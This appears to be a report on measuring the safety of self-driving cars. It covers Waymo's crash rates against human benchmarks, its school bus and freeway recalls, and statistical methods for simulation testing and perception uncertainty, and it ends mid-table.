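The best available human benchmark comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's two.

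With two fatal crashes, the 95% interval is 0.24 to 7.2 crashes, so Waymo's cars could be in anywhere from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance, so the record is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The result also depends on the benchmark. The national rate of 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would give only three expected crashes, so two would be unremarkable. But that rate counts crashes instead of vehicles and includes freeways. The IIHS rate is closer to Waymo's driving, though it isn't adjusted for the streets its cars use most.

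If Waymo has no more fatal crashes in these areas, it will need a total of about 328 million miles for the interval to rule out that its fleet is as dangerous as human drivers. If it has one more, it will need about 400 million. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June, according to Waymo (2026), so it would take about three months to reach the lower total and seven to reach the higher one. Checking the record repeatedly until it passes would make a false success more likely.

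Even a statistically significant result would show only that fewer people die in crashes involving Waymo cars. Other people's mistakes appear to have started all three fatal crashes, so the deaths show little about how often Waymo's software makes a fatal mistake.

### The main objections

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Waymo says other researchers can download its data and repeat the calculations. Its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, most recently in a 2025 paper that compared crash rates by crash type over 56.7 million miles. Peer review is good evidence that the method is sound, but that paper covers only about a fifth of the current mileage.

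Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check in a preprint covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. This leaves out Waymo's very minor bumps, since human drivers never report theirs. They counted 64 Waymo crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had, and found 81% fewer injury crashes. The analysis is independent of Waymo, but it relies on crash descriptions and mileage that Waymo supplied.

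The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the reduction is 76% using the IIHS figures. For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% there. In Austin, they found a rate 3% above that of human drivers, but based on two crashes.

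The correction for unreported crashes is open to challenge because it is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between cities. Without it, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The results for serious injuries and airbags don't use the correction. If human drivers fail to report some of those crashes too, these results understate Waymo's advantage.

Some critics point out that Waymo's cars drive on easier roads. Quartz notes that they use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same districts removes only part of this difference. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. This may make Waymo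 look less safe than it is, since driving late at night is more dangerous and 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

A larger gap is that Waymo excludes freeways, because its cars have driven too few miles on them for a meaningful comparison. The 95% figure therefore covers only surface streets, and cars with an excellent record there could still be dangerous at 65 miles per hour.

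Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be injured. In the IIHS study, about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Of those crashes, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% when somebody was on board. But airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo car is carrying anyone, and the fleet has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, the same as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars can explain only part of the benefit.

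Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. But Waymo's serious-injury record would beat even a stricter benchmark by a wide margin. If careful drivers had 30% fewer serious-injury crashes than average, they would have had about 41 over this distance, and Waymo's three would be 93% fewer. The record on deaths has no such margin, since the same adjustment would reduce the expected fatal crashes from six to about four.

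Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re studied third-party insurance claims, which other people make for damage or injury, across just over 25 million miles of driving. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims can include crashes that drivers hide from the police, and they come closer to measuring responsibility. But people do not claim for every crash, and Waymo was a partner in this study too.

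### Why other fleets are hard to compare

American companies must report their crashes, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues limited their comparison with human drivers to Waymo because its competitors publish little or no mileage.

Raw crash counts are misleading without the number of miles driven. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 crashes on California's dashboard for automated vehicles between January and 19 November 2026. This mostly reflects the size of its fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while the rate per mile fell.

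Tesla, which runs robotaxis in Austin, reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to the following March, according to Understanding AI. How much those eight months show about safety depends on how far the cars drove. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a million miles without an injury crash would be good evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers, but 100,000 miles would mean very little, because human drivers would usually cover that distance without one too. Tesla also redacts most of the important details in its crash reports, so outsiders can't judge what happened.

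Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary that runs robotaxis in Las Vegas, has a much smaller fleet than Waymo. Teoh and colleagues reviewed 53 of its crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that ten (19%) might have been serious enough to report to the police. The share was 18% for Waymo and 35% for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in 2023. These shares measure how severe the reported crashes were, not how often the cars crashed, so a company can have a low share because it has few serious crashes or because it has many minor ones.

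California's published mileage for companies with testing permits totalled more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The total includes supervised driving, so it can't be compared with Waymo's rider-only miles.

American reporting rules do not cover Chinese fleets, such as Baidu's Apollo service. Comparing their crashes per mile with Waymo's would mix differences in software with differences in roads, traffic and reporting. A fair comparison would first measure each fleet against human drivers in its own cities, using the same definition of a crash.

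### School buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin documented 19 more cases. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

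The cars had usually detected the bus and stopped or slowed down, but then drove on too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation to the regulator. The company had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could treat it as blocking the school bus and move it. No component had broken, but the software had applied a sensible rule in a situation where it was dangerous.

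Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December. Its safety chief said the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But by 1 December, Austin had issued a 20th citation, for a violation committed after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and the company refused.

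In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency had found that most of the known violations happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

The regulator's finding shows that the update did not eliminate the fault, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty software was on the road for about three months, when the fleet was driving some 2 million miles a week. In the year after the update, the fleet drove between four and eight times as far. Violations per mile could therefore have fallen by three quarters without reducing the total number of violations. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Without those figures, nobody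 outside the company can check the claim that its cars are better than humans around stopped school buses.

None of these violations injured anyone, so they did not affect Waymo's injury rate. If one in every 1,000 illegal passes hit a child, there would be about a 97% chance that none of Austin's 20 violations or the six that Atlanta's schools recorded would do so. Koopman warned that a purely statistical standard would miss this kind of fault. Waymo corrected its software because people had recorded what the cars did, long before crash statistics could have revealed the problem.

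### Construction zones

Waymo opened freeway service in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. Waymo described more than a dozen such cases in its report to the regulator (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company suspended its freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July.

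On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. A DMV spokesman called the cars' freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but also suspended freeway rides in its other cities.

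The DMV restricted Waymo only on the roads where its cars had repeatedly failed, which kept the safety benefit the company had demonstrated elsewhere. The decision is consistent with Waymo's crash statistics, since those cover surface streets, where the company may continue to operate. The danger is also mainly to construction workers, who would make up a tiny share of the people in any overall injury count.

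Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return to California's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A few weeks without an incident would be weak evidence of that, because the cars had been back on the freeways for about four months after the previous correction when three of them drove into the closure near Burlingame.

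## Testing rare dangers in scenarios and simulation

A self-driving car may drive for weeks without encountering a closed freeway lane, but engineers can set one up on a test track in a morning, or run thousands of variations in a simulator overnight. These tests concentrate on situations in which cars crash. To estimate a crash rate from the results, engineers have to know how often each situation occurs on the road, and the simulated car and its surroundings have to behave like the real ones.

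### From scenarios to a risk

Engineers call a type of situation a scenario. Written as a formula, the measure of risk that Op den Camp and de Gelder use is

*risk = sum of (exposure × crash probability × severity)*

Suppose a city has only three dangerous scenarios. Exposure is how often the car meets each one, and severity is the chance that a crash seriously injures someone.

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Crashes per encounter | Serious injuries per crash | Serious injuries per 100 million miles |
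|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in closely | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.02 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Another driver runs a red light | 10 | 1 in 500 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Total | | | | 0.72 |

The pedestrian scenario accounts for 2% of the encounters but 69% of the risk. Halving its crash probability would reduce the total risk by about a third, while preventing every cut-in crash would reduce it by only 3%.

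*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates exposure to a scenario by counting how often it occurs in recordings of real driving. Software tags each activity, such as braking or changing lanes, then searches for the combination of tags that defines the scenario. Simulations can be used to estimate the probability and severity of a crash.

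*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that exposure also depends on the car. The recordings in the case study it discusses came from experienced human drivers following a set route. A robotaxi that leaves longer gaps than those drivers would probably have more cars cutting in front of it, so engineers need to correct the human figures with data from the robotaxi.

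### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Suppose engineers simulate the pedestrian scenario many times, choosing the distance and speeds at random, as often as they occur in real traffic. If the crash probability is *p*, then *n* runs produce about *np* crashes, and this count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(*np*). The relative error is therefore about 1 ÷ √(*np*), and reducing it to 10% takes

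*n = 100 ÷ p*

runs, or enough to see about 100 crashes. That means 200,000 runs for the pedestrian scenario and 10 million for the cut-in, and the engineers may want to repeat them after every software update.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let *P(x)* be the probability of case *x* in real traffic, *q(x)* its probability in the test, and *c(x)* the probability that it ends in a crash. Multiplying and dividing by *q(x)* gives

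*p = sum of P(x) c(x) = sum of q(x) × [P(x) ÷ q(x)] × c(x)*

Engineers can therefore choose cases according to *q*, multiply each crash by the likelihood ratio, *P(x)* ÷ *q(x)*, and divide the total by the number of runs. If a case is ten times as common in the test as on the road, each crash in it counts as a tenth of a crash.

The table divides the pedestrian scenario by how far ahead the pedestrian appears, and shows the average result of 1,000 runs.

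| Distance ahead | Share in real traffic | Crash probability | Share in the test | Weight | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 m | 99% | 0 | 20% | 4.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 20 m | 0.9% | 2% | 40% | 0.0225 | 8 | 0.18 |
| Under 10 m | 0.1% | 32% | 40% | 0.0025 | 128 | 0.32 |

The car crashes in 136 of the 1,000 runs, but their weights add up to 0.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct probability of 1 in 2,000. Reaching a relative error of 10% now takes about 1,800 runs instead of 200,000.

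The method works only if the test includes every kind of situation in which the car might crash. Even then, the estimate can be misleading if some of those situations are too rare in the test. Suppose the software doesn't recognise people carrying mattresses, so the car also hits one in every 1,000 pedestrians who appear more than 20 metres ahead. The true crash probability is then 1 in 670, almost three times as high. Only 200 of the test runs have a pedestrian appearing that far ahead, and there is an 82% chance that none of them ends in a crash. The engineers would then still estimate 1 in 2,000, with a small calculated error. If one of the 200 did end in a crash, its weight of 4.95 would raise the estimate to about 1 in 180. The method is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over many tests, but a company may run the test only once.

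### Simulated traffic that provokes crashes

Importance sampling becomes much harder when many vehicles interact over a whole journey, because each run's weight is a product of ratios, one for every altered decision. If engineers alter too many decisions, the weights vary so widely that a few runs dominate the result. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) avoids this by altering one vehicle's behaviour at a time, and only at dangerous moments.

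In Feng and colleagues' simulation, vehicles normally drive like people in recordings of real traffic. At each step, the software estimates whether any nearby vehicle could cause a crash within about a second. If one could, the most threatening vehicle may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a neural network. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. They derived the reward from the variance of the estimate of the crash rate, so the network learns to provoke crashes in a way that makes the estimate precise, rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. Nearly all moments in traffic are harmless and useless for training, so they removed more than 99% of the time steps from the training data, which is why they call the learning "dense".

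The table compares how many runs are needed in each kind of traffic to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. At 90% confidence, that precision requires about 30 crashes in ordinary traffic.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in provoking traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
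| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the first simulation, the provoking traffic caused about 20,000 times as many crashes per run as ordinary traffic, and the weighted crash rate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues checked this against 234 million ordinary runs, but those contained only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a small bias. On the tracks, a real car ran Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, and responded to virtual vehicles. The track results are also less certain than the simulation results, because they come from only 156 drives. A fault that appeared in one of every 300 provoked drives would have had a 59% chance of not appearing in any of them.

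Feng and colleagues varied only the movements of other vehicles and the layout of the road, not the weather or the light. They call their method "unbiased" because it gives the same average result as their ordinary simulated traffic. Any error in that traffic therefore carries over to the method's results.

Researchers at the University of Michigan, including some of the same team, have since tried to make the ordinary traffic more realistic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues give each simulated driver a small chance of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They then adjust how often each kind of human error occurs until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. The resulting traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker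 evidence of realism than it looks, because the researchers had tuned the traffic to crash statistics.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports simulated tests of the driving software Autoware. Over about 3,500 laps of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, Autoware crashed once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The true ratio may be somewhat smaller if the simulation counted light contacts that people would never report. The software received the exact position of every vehicle, so the crash rate doesn't include the effect of perception errors. Commercial robotaxis run different software, so the result doesn't show how safe they are.

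The simulation also revealed faults the researchers had not been looking for. In one roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid a vehicle that was edging in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. At another junction, Autoware stopped on a green light for a car facing a red one, because Autoware's prediction software ignored traffic lights.

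*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes other ways to produce dangerous scenarios, such as adjusting a scenario step by step until it causes a collision, or having a large language model generate collision paths. These methods can find faults quickly, but engineers can't use them to estimate a crash rate unless they also know how likely each scenario is. This limit also applies to Waymo's comparison with its always attentive driver. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, and the company doesn't use them to estimate an overall crash rate.

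### What near misses can predict

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so engineers would like to use them to predict crashes. One measure of a near miss is the time to collision, which Regulation 157 uses in its rule for cut-ins. Another is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Autoware completed 150 test runs at a pedestrian crossing without a collision, but its post-encroachment times varied. In 140 runs it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path, and in six it drove through less than a second after.

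Suppose a fleet records the shortest time to collision in each encounter. It has 10,000 encounters under 2 seconds, 1,000 under 1.5 seconds, 100 under 1 second and 10 under half a second. The number falls by a factor of ten with each half second, so if the pattern continues to zero seconds, the expected number of crashes is one.

Extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to predict floods higher than any on record, provides a curve for this extrapolation. Once an encounter has passed a threshold such as 2 seconds, the probability that it goes at least *y* seconds further is approximately

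*(1 + ky ÷ s)^(−1/k)*

where *s* sets how quickly the numbers fall and *k* sets the shape of the curve. As *k* approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/s), which matches the fleet's numbers if *s* is 0.217 seconds.

A smaller fleet can't determine *k* accurately. If it has only 100 encounters under 2 seconds, on average 10 of them will be under 1.5 seconds when *k* is zero, and about 13 when *k* is 0.1. Chance could easily hide that difference, but the curve with *k* at 0.1 predicts 15 times as many crashes.

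Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues applied the theory to recordings of ordinary driving. The predicted crash rates were consistent with traffic statistics, and the method required much less driving than waiting for crashes to happen. But the predictions depended heavily on the choice of near-miss measure.

The extrapolation fails when crashes have different causes from near misses. A car that brakes early for every pedestrian it detects will have few near misses, but it will hit a pedestrian at full speed if fog hides that person completely. Engineers could not have predicted this crash from the car's near misses. If they rely on the car's own sensors to record near misses, the record will also omit any involving people the car never detected. Conversely, a car that predicts pedestrians' movements accurately may pass close behind them and so have many near misses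 without a high risk of crashing.

### From an acceptance criterion to a test target

Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer converts its acceptance criterion into a validation target, the result that a particular test must reach. For road testing, the target is usually a distance driven without a failure, calculated with the formula for failure-free miles. The standard's worked example uses a confidence of only 67%, and raising it to 99% would roughly quadruple the distance.

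Manufacturers can shorten the distance by setting a limit on the dangerous behaviour instead of the harm. Suppose a criterion allows false braking to cause one rear-end collision every 4 million miles. If the manufacturer assumes that every case of false braking causes a collision, it needs 12 million miles without one for 95% confidence. But many do no harm, so the acceptable rate is higher:

*acceptable rate of behaviour = acceptable rate of harm ÷ probability that the behaviour causes harm*

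If another car is following closely in 20% of false braking events, and its driver fails to stop in 10% of those, only 2% of false braking events cause a collision. The limit becomes one false braking event every 80,000 miles, and the test distance falls to 240,000 miles. These probabilities may depend on the system. If the car tends to brake falsely in dense traffic, so that another car is close behind in 80% of events, the test has to be four times as long.

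*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets limits for individual scenarios by comparing the tolerable rate for events of each severity with how often the car encounters the scenario. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) similarly converts a limit on crashes into a limit on how often the car may behave dangerously within a scenario.

Suppose the limit for the pedestrian scenario is 0.3 serious injuries per 100 million miles. The car meets the scenario 5,000 times over that distance, and a fifth of crashes cause serious injury, so it may crash in at most 1.5 of the 5,000 encounters, or 1 in 3,333. The car in the first table exceeds this limit because its crash probability is 1 in 2,000. An improved car would pass at 95% confidence after 10,000 random simulated encounters without a crash. It would have to drive 200 million miles on the road to meet the scenario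 that often.

If each scenario has its own limit, a company can raise the number of injuries allowed by splitting a scenario into several. For example, splitting the pedestrian scenario into "from behind a van" and "from behind a car", with the same limit for each, doubles the injuries allowed in that scenario. The limits for all scenarios therefore have to add up to the overall acceptance criterion.

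Exposure is also an estimate, so its uncertainty has to be included. Betschinske and colleagues give the rule from ISO 21448, which adds the chances of error. If engineers are 97.5% confident in each of the upper limits on exposure and crash probability, they can be at least 95% confident in the product of the two limits.

Duplicate systems can reduce testing much further. If two independent sensor systems each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Engineers could then test each system over about 30,000 encounters instead of testing the pair over 300 million. But if fog blinds both systems in one of every 100,000 encounters, the pair will fail about 1,000 times as often as this calculation predicts.

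### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator may be least accurate in the rare cases that engineers most want to study, especially if the danger comes from the sensors. To reproduce lidar in fog, for example, it must calculate how droplets scatter each laser pulse, accurately enough to cause the same perception errors as real fog. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not yet accurate enough for simulation to replace road testing completely. Even small errors can change the results significantly.

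Some simulations avoid this problem by leaving out perception, as Liu and colleagues did with Autoware, but this also leaves out many functional insufficiencies. Suppose a car with perfect perception crashes in 1 in 2,000 pedestrian encounters, but its real sensors detect 1 in 400 pedestrians too late to avoid a crash. The true crash probability is then about 1 in 330, six times as high. Running the simulation ten million more times would make the 1 in 2,000 estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't account for the late detections.

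Importance sampling doesn't remove this kind of error, and it relies heavily on the probabilities of rare cases. In the worked example, the pedestrian appears less than 10 metres ahead in 0.1% of encounters. If engineers based that figure on 10 cases in 10,000 recordings, the true share could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. The crash probability could then be from 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 1,300, however many simulations they ran.

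Engineers can check a simulator against reality by driving a car through a manoeuvre on a track, repeating it in simulation, and comparing the braking, the path and the distance at which the car detects each object. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that test results count as evidence only if the manufacturer has validated its tools, including the models of sensors, vehicles and people.

Developers can also feed recorded sensor data into new software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice. The recordings contain real fog and glare, so developers don't need a sensor model. However, the recorded scene doesn't change if the new software brakes earlier or takes a different path. Recordings also become less representative if the company changes a sensor or moves it elsewhere on the car.

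Track tests use real sensors and let the car respond. At Mcity, Liu and colleagues used low robotic platforms that carry a dummy car or a dummy child and survive a collision. A Tesla Model 3 using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, passed all ten test cases. Even if the researchers had chosen those cases at random, ten passes would be consistent with a crash probability as high as 26%. Track tests can expose errors in a simulator, but they are far too few to measure a low crash rate.

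All these checks are most convincing for common situations. If a simulator correctly predicts how often a car brakes hard in dry daylight, that is only weak evidence that it can predict how the car will respond to a pedestrian in dark clothing on a wet night. A stronger test would be to predict how many injury crashes a large fleet will have in the coming year and compare the prediction with the actual number. Waymo has had enough injury crashes for such a comparison, but too few deaths to do the same for fatal crashes.

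Betschinske and colleagues reviewed about ten ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it. Simulation is more reliable for finding faults, because engineers can confirm each fault on a track, and for comparing two versions of the same software, because many of the simulator's errors affect both versions.

### Scenarios that nobody thought of

A scenario catalogue includes only situations that somebody has recorded or imagined. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite. Most databases cover a single region or country, so European researchers are connecting them to let engineers search them all at once. This will fill some gaps, but the combined search will still miss any danger that isn't in one of the databases.

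Testing also leaves gaps within known scenarios, because engineers can try only a limited number of distances and speeds and must assume that the car behaves similarly in between. Liu and colleagues rely on this assumption in a separate test of 14 driving skills, of which Autoware passed six. They treat a pass in one case as evidence about similar cases, over a narrower range when the case is riskier. Their claim of 95% confidence in a skill depends on this assumption, but Betschinske and colleagues cite research showing that it doesn't always hold. Autoware's fault in the roundabout seems to be an example, because it occurred only in one position.

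Simulating whole journeys can find faults like that one, because unusual combinations arise without anybody specifying them. But a simulator can combine only the things its programmers included. If it has no floodwater, it can't show that a car will drive into a flood.

To find dangers that nobody has imagined, companies have to drive on real roads. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the risk from unknown scenarios also meets the acceptance criterion, and it recommends exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests. Engineers can estimate how much is still undiscovered from how often new types of scenario appear. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple formula for this in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

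*chance that the next encounter is a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ encounters recorded*

Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 unusual encounters, one every 100 miles, and 40 types have appeared only once. The chance that the next unusual encounter is a new type is 1 in 2,500, so the fleet will meet a new type about every 250,000 miles. The imagined service of 10,000 robotaxis, which drives 500 million miles a year, would meet new types about 2,000 times a year. If one in 1,000 of those encounters killed somebody, unknown scenarios would cause two deaths a year. Human drivers would cause six deaths in total over the same distance.

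Betschinske and colleagues describe a method by Hauer and colleagues for calculating the chance that a scenario type of a given frequency is still missing from the data. A type that occurs once in a million miles has a 5% chance of not appearing in 3 million miles. If there are 1,000 types that rare, about 50 will still be missing from the data after 3 million miles, and the fleet will encounter one of them every 20,000 miles on average.

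These estimates depend on how engineers define a type. If they put every object on the road into one category, they will soon stop finding new types, but the car may still not recognise a mattress. Engineers may also miss a new type because the car's software misclassifies it, for example by recording a person carrying a mattress as a small van. Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed threshold for how complete a catalogue must be.

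The discovery rate is still useful for comparing places or seasons. If new types appear more often when a fleet enters another city or drives through its first winter, its catalogue is less complete for those conditions, and the company has good reason to expand more slowly there.

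## How a car can know that its perception is unreliable

A self-driving car is safer if its software can at least detect that something is wrong when the car meets an object its developers never recorded. The software can't check its list of objects against what is actually there, so it has to judge its reliability from indirect signs, such as low confidence, conflicting sensor readings, or an object whose classification keeps changing.

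### Noise, ignorance and confident error

A distant pedestrian in heavy rain may cover only a few pixels in the camera image, and even perfect software couldn't determine their exact position from those pixels. Engineers call uncertainty caused by noise in the data aleatoric uncertainty. More training data doesn't remove it, though a better sensor might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Software trained on few examples of wheelchairs may misjudge one even in perfect light, and more examples would help.

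A detector can also be wrong with high confidence. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which ordinary lidar software labelled an armchair on a road as part of the road surface. Such software divides a total probability of 100% among a fixed set of classes. Because it has no class for armchairs, it has to put the armchair in a familiar class, and it may give that class a probability of 97%. This is a functional insufficiency, and such a high probability gives the car no reason to slow down.

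Software can learn to estimate noise. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, use a detector that draws a box around each object and gives a variance, *σ²*, for the position of each edge. For an error *e*, training of this kind minimises

*e² ÷ 2σ² + ½ ln σ²*

The first term is large when the network gives a small variance but makes a large error, and the second is large whenever the variance is large. Their sum is lowest when the variance matches the typical squared error for that kind of image. In earlier work cited by Ries and colleagues, these variance estimates rose when an object was distant or partly hidden. They need only one run of the network, so they suit a car that has to respond in a fraction of a second. But the network learns them from familiar objects, so a low variance for an unfamiliar one, such as an armchair,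 is little evidence that the network's output is accurate.

### Calibrated confidence

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the detector is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a score of 0.8, which should be correct about 80% of the time. To measure calibration, engineers group detections by score and compare each group's average confidence with the share that is correct:

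*expected calibration error = sum of (group's share of detections × gap between confidence and share correct)*

Suppose 600 detections have an average confidence of 90% and 90% of them are correct, while another 400 have an average confidence of 70% but only 50% are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the detections. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08.

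Engineers can correct the scores by fitting a curve to labelled images, so that a raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.5 in this example. The correction is reliable only for images similar to those used to fit the curve. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather* (2026) tested several detectors in different conditions. One was poorly calibrated even in clear weather, with an error of 0.44, which rose to 0.58 at night. Fast detectors from the widely used YOLO family kept a low error in every kind of weather, so the problem depends partly on the detector's design.

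Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, trained a second model to turn a YOLO detector's outputs into probabilities. On ordinary driving images, the calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. But in fog, boxes that the model rated as about 9% likely to be real objects were real about 17% of the time. A car that relied on these probabilities would ignore real objects too readily in fog, where it is already likely to miss some.

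Calibration also covers only the objects that a detector reports, because a missed object has no score to calibrate. In the same study, the detector missed 11% to 18% of objects even when boxes with scores as low as 0.1% counted as detections. The detector was trained on general photographs and processed single images, so a robotaxi's software should miss far fewer objects, but calibration would not cover the ones it did miss.

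### Ensembles and unfamiliar objects

One way to measure a model's ignorance is to train several networks for the same task, each from a different random start, and compare their answers. The networks tend to agree on familiar objects, because the training data determine the answer, and to differ on unfamiliar ones. Suppose five networks each give a 60% probability that an object is a pedestrian. They agree that the image is ambiguous. If three networks say 96% and two say 6%, the average is also 60%, but now the networks disagree about what they have detected. If *p* is each network's probability and *m* is their average, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

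*m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p*

The total uncertainty is 0.24 in both cases. When all five networks agree, the variance between their predictions is zero, so all of the uncertainty is noise. When they disagree, the variance is 0.19, so about four fifths of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, but the car still has to wait for every run. Both methods fail when all the networks or runs make the same mistake, which is likely if they rely on the same training data and it had no examples of the object on the road, such as an armchair.

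Li and colleagues compared such methods with their own on STU, a set of lidar recordings for which people had placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on the road. To train their software, they raised random patches of road into smooth bumps and labelled the bumps as unfamiliar. The software also learned to correct for classes such as road having far more lidar points than classes such as bicycle. In the table, average precision summarises how well a method separates unfamiliar points from familiar ones across all thresholds. The last column is calculated from the object scores that Li and colleagues report.

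| Method | Average precision for points | Unfamiliar objects found | Flagged objects that were unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
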